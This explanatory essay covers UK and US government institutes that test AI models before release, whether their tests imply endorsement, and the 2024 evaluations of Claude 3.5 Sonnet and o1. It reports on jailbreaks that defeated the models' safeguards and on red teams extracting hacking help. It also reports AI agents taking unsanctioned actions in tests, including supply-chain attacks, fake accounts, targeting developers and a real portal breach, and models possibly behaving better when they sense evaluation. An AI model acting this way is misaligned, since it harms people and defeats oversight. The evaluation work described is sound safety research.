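# Government testing of AI models before release as an implied endorsement

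## What are the two institutes, and can they stop a release?

The governments of the United Kingdom and the United States each run a small institute that tests advanced AI models, often before their public release. Developers grant access by agreement, and no law requires them to. In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published another of OpenAI's o1. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, lists both on its blog as pre-deployment evaluations.

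A company in that position can launch its model and truthfully tell customers that two governments tested it, even though neither government could have refused the launch. A customer may not know that, and may take the testing as a sign that officials reviewed the model and allowed its release. This is called implied endorsement, the impression that an official body has approved a product when it has only been involved with the product and has stated no approval.

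In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before the developer releases it. Safeguards are measures meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. For example, developers may train it to refuse certain requests or filter its output. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. The developer writes the card, so an outside tester's findings can reach the public in the developer's words.

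### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's government founded the UK institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces it to a taskforce that ministers had announced that April. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave the reasons for founding it. Companies did most of the testing of the most advanced models themselves, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also needed a government, because checking whether a model helps with a weapon or an attack on the state draws on very sensitive knowledge. Sunak later told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework," in a May 2026 report that also ran in The Indian Express as *Inside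 the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

In a note on its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said it would examine whether a model makes a chemical, biological or cyber attack much easier, how the model affects its users, whether it can act on its own in dangerous ways (for instance, by copying itself or deceiving people), and how well its safeguards hold.

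Testers start with automated question sets, which cover many topics in little depth, and use the results to decide what to examine more closely. Experts then red-team the model, trying to get dangerous help from it or break its safeguards. Uplift studies compare what a malicious person could do with the model and with existing tools such as a search engine. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a longer task to carry out by itself. In one early exercise with the company Faculty AI, basic prompting got past a language model's safeguards immediately.

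The institute also said in 2024 that it could not test every model released. It chose models by roughly estimating their danger from the computing power used to train them and how accessible they would be. So the lack of a British test has never been a judgment on a model.

The institute was part of DSIT from its start until July 2026, when the Prime Minister split up the department. Responsibility for the institute then moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute had two dozen researchers in early 2024 and, by the New York Times's count, roughly 100 employees in May 2026.

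Its funding has grown too. The taskforce started with £100 million, and DSIT promised to maintain the 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported a further £240 million in June 2025. The Mint column *AI oversight* put the annual budget at about £66 million in September 2026, and a month later AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported another £120 million.

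### The American institute

The Biden administration announced the US institute in the same month as the British one and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that it had $10 million and around a dozen staff. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026) reports that it still receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Mint's figure of £66 million for the British institute is about $88 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times report, which roughly matches that ratio.

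The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after "super intelligence," the president's preferred term for AI. Its testing remit is narrower than the British institute's original one. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page directs it to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The page also gives it jobs that have little to do with a buyer's safety, including assessing the AI systems of American adversaries and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

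In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It added that developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This is useful because evaluators learn little about what a model knows if it refuses every dangerous question. But the results measure the model's underlying ability and don't show how the product will behave once the company restores the safeguards and starts selling it.

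The institute's place in government is not fully settled. AP calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A few weeks earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information, which cited an unnamed official, of a plan to move three senior staff to the White House. Critics who spoke to AP feared that political appointees might alter or tone down the institute's findings in deference to the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the institute more prominence and money.

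### No power to refuse

The two institutes have no legal power to forbid or delay a release. Their governments did not create them as regulators or licensing bodies, and they do not write or enforce binding rules or decide whether a model may be sold.

The British institute's founding document was a policy paper that ministers laid before Parliament, not an Act. In it, DSIT wrote that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation" and would not be responsible for any release decision. Because ministers set up the institute by announcement, they can also move it that way, as they did when they transferred it to the Cabinet Office. The institute also has no right to see a model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* says its access depends on voluntary agreements, and notes reports from September 2026 that the White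 House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until an American review was done.

The US institute operates under directives from the commerce secretary and under the president's AI Action Plan, a July 2025 policy document. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that it still lacked permanent legal standing. The next month, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the institute into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill (House Science Committee, 2026) leaves the question of the institute's powers to a study, which could recommend "any additional authority" the institute should have. As of mid-September, none of the AI bills the committee had cleared over the summer had reached the House floor, according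 to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI security did not create a veto over releases either. It told agencies to develop a framework for early government access to models, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly barred interpreting the framework as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

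Araujo and colleagues argue that the institutes' lack of power spared them the procedures and political fights that come with regulation, and so let them stay small, quick and full of specialists. They also think that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because a company that refused might have faced tougher rules later. If so, the institutes have some leverage over whether developers grant access, but a company that has granted it may still release whatever it likes.

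### What the institutes tell the public about safety

In its 2024 note, the UK institute describes its evaluations as incomplete and preliminary, and adds that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It gives developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy and describes itself as a "secondary check." DSIT's founding paper had already ruled out treating an evaluation as a pass/fail test. Outside official documents, techUK (2024), a trade body for technology firms, summarised the note as meaning that the tests are not stamps of "safe" or "unsafe," and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reported in August 2026 that the institute neither approves nor bans models.

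NIST's page for the US institute has no disclaimer like the British one. It doesn't offer to certify models as safe, but it doesn't warn against reading a test that way either. The closest it comes is a promise to "establish voluntary agreements with private sector SI developers and evaluators," where SI stands for super intelligence. A careful reader can infer from the word "voluntary" that the institute issues no permits. That takes more effort than reading a flat denial, and a customer who sees a line about government testing in a launch announcement is unlikely to make the inference.

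### Three meanings of "endorsement"

People who argue about whether these institutes endorse models can easily talk past each other, because the word covers at least three situations.

One kind of endorsement is a stated approval, in which an official body declares that a product is safe or fit for release. The British institute has said it does not aim to do this, and the American one does not list certification among its tasks. Anyone who accuses them of this kind of endorsement is wrong about what they do.

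Official involvement can also create an impression of endorsement by itself, even if nobody in government praises the model. A customer only has to learn of the test and assume it works like tests of other products. AP contrasts AI testing with car testing, in which the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and prescribes national safety standards. Someone used to that system could reasonably assume that a government test of an AI model is similarly backed by national standards. Whether many people do assume this is an empirical question that a disclaimer can't settle.

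The last is the inference that an institute consented because it saw the model and raised no public objection. This inference is weak for both institutes. The UK institute aims to publish only a selection of its results, and withholds proprietary, sensitive or national security material. The US institute had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026, when, according to AP, Congress began asking why. Silence might mean that the testers found nothing, found a fault that the developer then fixed, or found one and kept it confidential.

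If an agency could block a release and did not, it would in effect be permitting that release. A veto would therefore answer the complaint that government testing cannot stop a release, but it would also make the government's approval real.

### The charge and the reply

The charge of endorsement is strongest in the second sense, that testing gives the impression of approval. Government testing carries an authority that no private laboratory has. Araujo and colleagues write of the institutes' "state-backed legitimacy," though they are discussing international coordination. The developer decides whether to grant access and, after seeing the results, whether to release the model. A bad result cannot legally stop the release, and the developer can advertise that the model was tested. On this view, the developer benefits from the public's trust without giving the public any power to refuse the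 release.

The British government has made the charge harder to dismiss. The founding paper that disclaimed any judgement of safety also said the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" of AI. In February 2025, when ministers gave the institute its present name, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* went further and presented it as a way to boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake. Looking for faults and raising confidence are not strictly contradictory aims, since people can gain confidence from knowing that somebody competent is looking. But a government that wants its testing body to raise public confidence has little reason to complain when the public treats the tests as reassurance.

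The reply is that without the institutes, the same companies would launch the same models based only on their own tests, with faults that outsiders now catch. In an example from the New York Times report, the UK institute's red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking tips out of it. The testers passed their results to the company, as they do with every developer. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that the companies try to fix what it finds and report back. CAISI likewise lists "voluntary product improvements" among the benefits of its agreements. Both accounts come from the testers, and neither includes a count of faults repaired or an independent check that the repairs worked.

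Defenders can also argue that the institutes' findings are poor advertising for the models, because the UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. This argument holds only if customers hear about the gaps as well as the testing.

Even if the institutes cannot block a release, their tests could lead a company to fix a dangerous fault. The same tests could also leave buyers more confident than the results warrant. How much weight each of these effects deserves depends on how often developers act on the findings and on what the public learns about the tests beyond the fact that they took place.

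## What do the access agreements allow?

The public knows the American agreements mainly from press releases, and the British ones from short memoranda that barely mention testing. How much testers can find depends on which version of the model they receive, whether the developer has reduced its safeguards, and how long they have it. A tester who gets an early version for three days, with every safeguard on, can honestly report finding very little. How much anyone else learns depends on who may see the results and who decides whether to publish them. What happens if the developer withdraws also matters.

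### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do. The memoranda set up access to each company's "major new models" before and after public release, and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding.

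NIST did not disclose what makes a model "major," whether testers would get the finished version, whether safeguards would be on or off, or how many days testers would have. It also did not say who would decide on publication or what would happen if a company withdrew. The memoranda were not binding, so a company that withdrew would presumably face no legal penalty.

Who may see the results is only partly clear. The US institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, which would be hard to do without sharing findings. The UK government had already announced that the two countries would share vital information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic had already let the British institute test Claude 3.5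 Sonnet before its release, and that the British institute had passed its results to the US institute.

At the time, the Commerce Department also planned to make developers report how they tested their models and protected them from theft. It would have done this under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence. Communications Daily (2024) reported that the department had not finalised the reporting rules. A duty to report would not have required developers to hand over their models.

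By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect its instructions from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware identifies the partners as OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI did not disclose which terms changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies gained or gave up some control over the testing.

It announced the renegotiation on 5 May, together with new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These provide for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and "targeted research." The institute said developers "frequently" reduce or remove safeguards, but this describes their usual practice so far and doesn't commit any of the three companies to doing so for a given model. The length of testing, control over publication and the consequences of withdrawal remain undisclosed.

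CAISI has said that evaluators from across the US government may join the tests and that they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. This lets a small institute borrow expertise. For example, a specialist in biological weapons can judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build one, which a software engineer may be unable to do. A developer who gives CAISI a model may therefore also be showing it to other parts of the government.

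The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which are systems and premises the government has approved for secret material. Some questions about weapons or attacks on government networks are secret, as are the correct answers, so testers can't send them to a model over an ordinary internet connection. The public is therefore unlikely to see the results. If a developer's staff lack clearance for the details, the developer might learn only that its model had a problem in some area.

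Companies also had self-interested reasons to sign. Tom's Hardware noted that the new agreements came one day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory reviews before release. Anthropic renegotiated access with one part of the government while fighting the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons.

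### The British arrangements

The UK AI Safety Institute's access goes back to the Bletchley summit, but accounts differ on how firmly companies committed to it there. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* describes a voluntary commitment by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to give the AI Safety Institute their latest advanced models before release. The AI Safety Institute wrote more cautiously in its own 2024 note that countries and leading companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating on testing," which a company could do without collaborating on testing for a particular launch.

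The British government has since signed a memorandum with each of three developers. None of them is legally binding, and they differ in what they offer the testers:

- In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed that February, the parties agreed to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. They set no terms for testing.
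- The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. It provides that the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, and it has no testing terms either.
- In December came the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), under which Google DeepMind provides "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months.

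Google's promise is the most specific of the three, but the memorandum does not define "priority", which could mean ahead of other outside testers, ahead of the public, or just quickly. On the same day, the institute and the company announced a separate research memorandum. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes that agreement as focused on foundational safety and security research, so it is not obviously a testing contract.

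The best public evidence about which version of a model testers receive, and the state of its safeguards, comes from particular tests. Anthropic disclosed that in 2024 the institute tested a "near-final" Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum from that June, guessed that the testers had only very shallow access, since Anthropic would probably have advertised anything deeper. The post noted that Anthropic described its techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testing groups turn its safety filters down or off. The post warned that testers with shallow access might miss a dangerous ability that users, with much more time and better methods, would later find.

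The guess about Anthropic is weak evidence about that test because it rests on the company's silence. Access seems to have deepened in some cases by the following year. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with both institutes in October 2025, and that the UK institute had referred to "deep system access" that developers supplied. This work was on testing and strengthening safeguards, and testers need the safeguards switched on and an understanding of how they work, so "deep access" does not always mean access to a model without safeguards.

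Developers have a reason to limit outsiders' access. More access creates more chances for somebody to tamper with the model, copy its design or steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A government tester who wants more access than an ordinary customer gets is asking the company to accept that risk.

The British memoranda set no minimum testing period. Across the industry, outside evaluators may get no time before a release, less than a week, or more than 20 working days, so a statement that an institute tested a model is hard to interpret if it doesn't say how long the testing lasted. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the British institute's position is that it tests models both before and after deployment, and that the best time to test is still unsettled.

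The institute chooses which parts of its results to publish. According to techUK, the institute also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. The memoranda do not show whether a developer may read a report in advance, ask for cuts or block it. They also set out no consequence for a developer that stops supplying models. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and the minister replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

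### Late access and a missing model

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 led to a public dispute over how early "pre-release" access has to be. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Critics also complained that the UK institute had received the model only after its public release. Google answered that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through safety checks by the institute and other outside testers. This reply did not establish that the institute had been involved before the launch.

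If the critics were right, Google fell short of the Bletchley commitment as the Ada Lovelace Institute describes it, but it broke no law. The memorandum Google signed in December would not have settled the matter either, because it provides for "priority" access without setting a deadline.

The case of Claude Mythos 5.1, part of Anthropic's line of models with strong hacking abilities, was clearer because nobody claimed that the institute had the model before release. Anthropic's relations with the British testers had seemed good. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and its sister model Fable before their release.

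Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the model came with relaxed safeguards and that the company restricted it to members of Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the UK institute had not received the model. Ruberry (2026) also wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit it.

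According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That claim needs qualifying if Google's critics were right about Gemini 2.5 Pro. IT Pro's narrower claim, that the institute had never previously been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, does not depend on the Google dispute.

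Anthropic gave comparable American organisations access, and its announcement stated that the model was available only to organisations in the United States. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed to MPs that nobody outside the United States had it. Anthropic had therefore treated the British testers like every other foreign organisation, but this was still a problem for the institute because it relied on special access.

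The European Union's experience suggests that foreign governments could face delays as well as refusals. After months of talks, its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 that same month but still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

### The White House request

Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly or, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, to the institute. Some British officials suspected that the company might have acted at the US government's request, but Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian retelling of the Financial Times report, noted that nobody had confirmed this. They had reason to suspect it, because in June the US government had used export controls to cut foreign users off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after officials discovered a way around the models'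 safeguards.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out."

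A real security concern lay behind the request. CNA described the request as coming amid a series of incidents in which AI systems had entered real computer systems without permission. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If a new model can find weaknesses in government networks, the government has an obvious interest in finding them before anyone else, even an ally, has the model.

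The request may explain the missing model. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that it led Anthropic to stop the British review, but the other reports are more careful. Mint, following Politico, wrote only that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request so far." The official described a standing policy, which supports a link because such a policy would have existed before 1 September. But the request as reported was about the order of testing, with the Americans going first. It doesn't by itself explain why the British still lacked the model weeks after American organisations had started using it. Perhaps the American review was still going on, or the government had asked for more than the reports described.

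The UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at the start of September, at almost the same time that Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. This is consistent with the policy if American testers had already finished with Astra, but the two companies may instead have responded differently to the same government.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. According to Reuters' account of that report, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, but the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed it in a speech the next day.

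The reversal let developers share models again but did not require them to. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest generation, but when Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome," according to NDTV Profit.

Observers had already disagreed about what the episode meant. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued in posts collected by The Next Web that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth," and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected worse, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led testing network as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If McBride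 is right, a British law requiring tests would solve only part of the problem. Britain could perhaps bar untested models from its market, but it could not easily compel a company in California to send it a model that the US government wanted to keep at home.

### Does dependence on goodwill soften the findings?

An institute that needs a developer's permission for every test has a reason to avoid annoying the developer. It could soften a bad finding, omit it, or withhold it until the developer has a fix to announce. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a delay is meant to protect the public or the institute's access, because security researchers routinely wait until a flaw is fixed before publishing it, to avoid helping attackers.

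Some official language fits the suspicion. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* combines, in one sentence, the admission that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way with the assurance that "huge strides are being made." The institute also lists "privileged access" to companies' development methods among the attractions of working there. But warm language is weak evidence. The institute did find that safeguards were improving, so the praise may have been accurate, and it appeared in a government press release, which ministers like to fill with good news.

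The memoranda give a better reason for concern because they combine testing with commercial plans. The Google memorandum covers both the testers' access to Google's models and the government's exploration of a "Gemini for Government" offer from the company. The OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda also combine security research with plans for using AI in public services. DSIT signed all three while it was the institute's parent department, so it was seeking the companies as suppliers and partners while its staff looked for faults in their products. Under the Google memorandum, taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competition for government contracts. That protects Google's rivals, but it doesn't protect a tester whose finding embarrasses a company that ministers want to work with.

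The institute's publications from the summer and autumn of 2026, however, suggest that pleasing its suppliers was not its main concern. In August it published an account of a cyber exercise in which Mythos 5 had targeted real software developers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the exercise involved seven models and 122 attempts, and that the testers identified 19 unsanctioned actions. On 28 September, four days after Politico revealed the White House request, AISI published a post titled "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations." A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. AISI chose that headline and date even though OpenAI had let it test the model only weeks before and British access to the next one was in doubt.

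XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagreed about how to explain the August findings. Both agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the test, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they had noticed they were being evaluated. The disagreement matters commercially because only the first explanation would reassure a customer.

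The White House's policy is a likelier reason than retaliation for Anthropic withholding Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September. Anthropic has not explained its decision, so other reasons are possible. The institute's August tests embarrassed Anthropic, but they also caught OpenAI's agents misbehaving, and OpenAI still supplied Astra. Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5.1 from every other organisation outside the United States, few of which had published criticism of the company. If Anthropic was retaliating, the institute might be less frank next time.

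The institute has published some damaging results about named companies, which counts against the claim that it always softens such results. But this can't show how often a finding was toned down or left out, because the evidence for that would be in drafts and unpublished reports. The undisclosed terms on publication are therefore very important. If developers have no right to change a report, the government could easily remove some of the suspicion by publishing those terms. The question is even harder to examine for the US institute, which had stopped publishing its reports.

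Defenders of the arrangement reply that testing can't work without trust. A developer is handing over an unreleased product, sometimes with its safeguards removed, and a leak could help a competitor or a criminal. It will be more willing to do this if the testers have kept earlier secrets and raised problems privately first. Mint reports that de Zoete, in his letter to MPs, credited the institute's "trusted relationships" with enabling it to test models that represent big jumps in capability. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* likewise presents the institute's wider research agreement with the company as building on two years of work together, including model testing.

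These accounts come from people with an interest in the relationships, but events give them some support. The institute went from general promises at Bletchley to regular tests before release and, in some cases, deep access to safeguards, without the help of any law. In early September 2026, with its record of discretion unchanged, it received Astra but not Mythos 5.1. Trust may well be necessary for access, but it was not enough once a developer or the US government had a reason to refuse.

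## What did the joint reports show, and what did they leave out?

The two joint reports of late 2024, on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on o1, each consist of a short web summary and a technical document of several dozen pages. Both models are long out of date, but the reports show step by step what a government test of an AI model involves.

The US and UK institutes discussed methods and findings with each other, but each chose and ran its own tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and called the testing "parallel." NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the web summary of the first report, describes "separate but complementary tests." Most of the published numbers therefore come from one government or the other, not both.

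### What each institute tested

The two technical documents carry the names the institutes then used, US AISI and UK AISI. Both cover biology, cyber, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet report also covers safeguards. The institutes divided the work like this:

- **Biology:** The US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, such as reading DNA sequences or finding the mistake in a lab protocol. The UK institute withheld its biology findings from both reports and gave no reason.
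- **Cyber:** The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately so that models were less likely to have seen the answers in training.
- **Software and AI development:** The US institute used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which a model has to make another machine learning model better or faster. The UK institute used its own collection of tasks, such as repairing a broken server or answering a question by browsing the web.
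- **Safeguards (Sonnet only):** Both institutes sent the model malicious requests, with and without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its training to refuse.

In the cyber and software tests, the institutes ran each model as an agent. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and a list of tools. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. They repeated this until the model finished or ran out of steps. Before the real test, staff tried the set-up on practice tasks and fixed any problems, since a model that cannot get its commands to run will look less capable than it is.

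The institutes also tested models that were already on the market. They compared the new Sonnet with its predecessor from June and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and o1 with all four of those models. The idea is that a new model adds less danger if criminals can already use an equally capable one. But the institutes didn't run every test on every comparison model. In the UK institute's cyber tests of the new Sonnet, for example, the "best reference model" was just the better of the old Sonnet and GPT-4o.

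The table gives the main scores from US AISI and UK AISI on Sonnet and from US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on o1.

| Test | Institute | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks, "technical non-expert" level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks, "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
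| MLAgentBench | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### What one score means

Sonnet's 32.5% score on Cybench comes from 40 challenges, each of which hides a "flag," usually a random string of characters, somewhere in a computer system. The model has to find a weakness, exploit it and submit the flag within 100 messages, with one action per message.

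The US institute gave Sonnet ten attempts at each of 40 challenges. It counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, a measure called Pass@10. Sonnet solved 13 challenges (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved one more (35%).

Pass@10 counts a challenge as solved whether one of the ten attempts succeeds or all of them do. Sonnet succeeded in all ten attempts at the LootStash challenge, which the first human team in the original competition had solved in two minutes, but in only two of ten at Delulu, which had taken the first human team 75 minutes. Across all challenges, 106 of the 400 individual attempts succeeded, or 26.5%. The pass@10 figure matters more if an attacker can check at once whether an attack has worked and easily try again, while the single-attempt rate matters more if one failure will get the attacker caught.

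The institutes also give a standard error for their scores, which mainly reflects how much the scores might have changed with a different selection of tasks. For Sonnet's 32.5%, it is about 7.5 percentage points. A gap of 2.5 points is well within that, and the technical report concludes that the difference was smaller than the measurement error.

The score also doesn't mean that Sonnet could do a third of a professional hacker's job, because the challenges are puzzles with known solutions, and neither Sonnet nor any comparison model solved any of the 16 that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes. On the other hand, the testers used one fairly simple agent design, spent much less than paying a person to do the tasks would have cost, and expected users with more time to get better results. The 32.5% is therefore closer to the minimum that people could get out of the model on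 this kind of puzzle than to the maximum.

The UK institute's experts rated each cyber task by the skill a person would need to solve it, with "apprentice" meaning one to three years of professional experience. Sonnet solved five of the 14 apprentice tasks (36%) and its predecessor solved four (29%), a difference of only one task. None of the models solved any of the three harder tasks.

The British testers followed up some failures by hand, giving the model hints or redirecting it to see how much help it needed. In one apprentice-level task, Sonnet still could not write a working exploit after a tester gave it the right strategy and part of the code. This result is more informative than a fail mark, because a human attacker might have supplied that kind of help.

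### Sonnet's abilities and its safeguards

Sonnet clearly beat its predecessor on the UK institute's general reasoning tasks, but the differences on other capability tests were often within the margin of error.

The biology results were mixed. Sonnet did worse than human experts on questions about cloning, lab protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on questions about tables. When the US institute gave it a programming environment with biology software, it did slightly better than the experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The experts in the original study had also been allowed to use tools for those questions, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The institute tested practical research skills and did not ask about biological weapons. It left open how much those skills would help someone who wanted to cause harm.

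The safeguards mostly failed against jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, Sonnet gave no useful help with 98% of the harmful requests in the US institute's test. With jailbreaks that were public or that had worked on the previous version of Sonnet, it complied with most harmful requests in every category tested. The institute graded the answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptional help), and under each of the four jailbreaks at least half scored 4 or 5.

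The UK institute reached the same conclusion. It found that jailbreaks developed against the old Sonnet also worked unchanged on the new one, and it judged that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests. The new model resisted some jailbreaks better than its predecessor and others worse.

This part of the report comes closest to a replication. Both institutes applied the same jailbreak to requests from the same public collection and graded the answers separately. In the UK institute's test, Sonnet complied with 78% of the requests on the first try and 98% within five tries. AI models did the grading, so the exact numbers call for some caution. The US institute's grader gave exactly the same score as its staff on only 32 of 50 sample answers, though it was usually within one point. The UK testers checked their grader by hand and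 agreed with it more than 90% of the time. Errors of that size could change the percentages a little, but the safeguards would still be weak.

Two other things limit what the results mean for the public. Most of the British tests measured whether the model went along with a request, not whether its answer was correct, and a wrong answer may be of little use to a criminal. Both institutes also tested only the safeguards built into the model, not the other measures a company can take against misuse.

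In a rare detail about access, an appendix says that the US institute's grader was a version of the new Sonnet that did not refuse harmful material and that Anthropic never offered to the public. So by autumn 2024 Anthropic had let the institute use such a version for at least one purpose. The report does not say whether the testers also used it to measure the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects.

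### The o1 report and the missing safeguards

US AISI and UK AISI tested an unfinished version of o1. It often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. It also lacked the full set of safety measures that OpenAI planned for the public version. The institutes wrote that a version better suited to using tools might score higher, and they made "no claims about the performance of other versions of o1," which included the version on sale.

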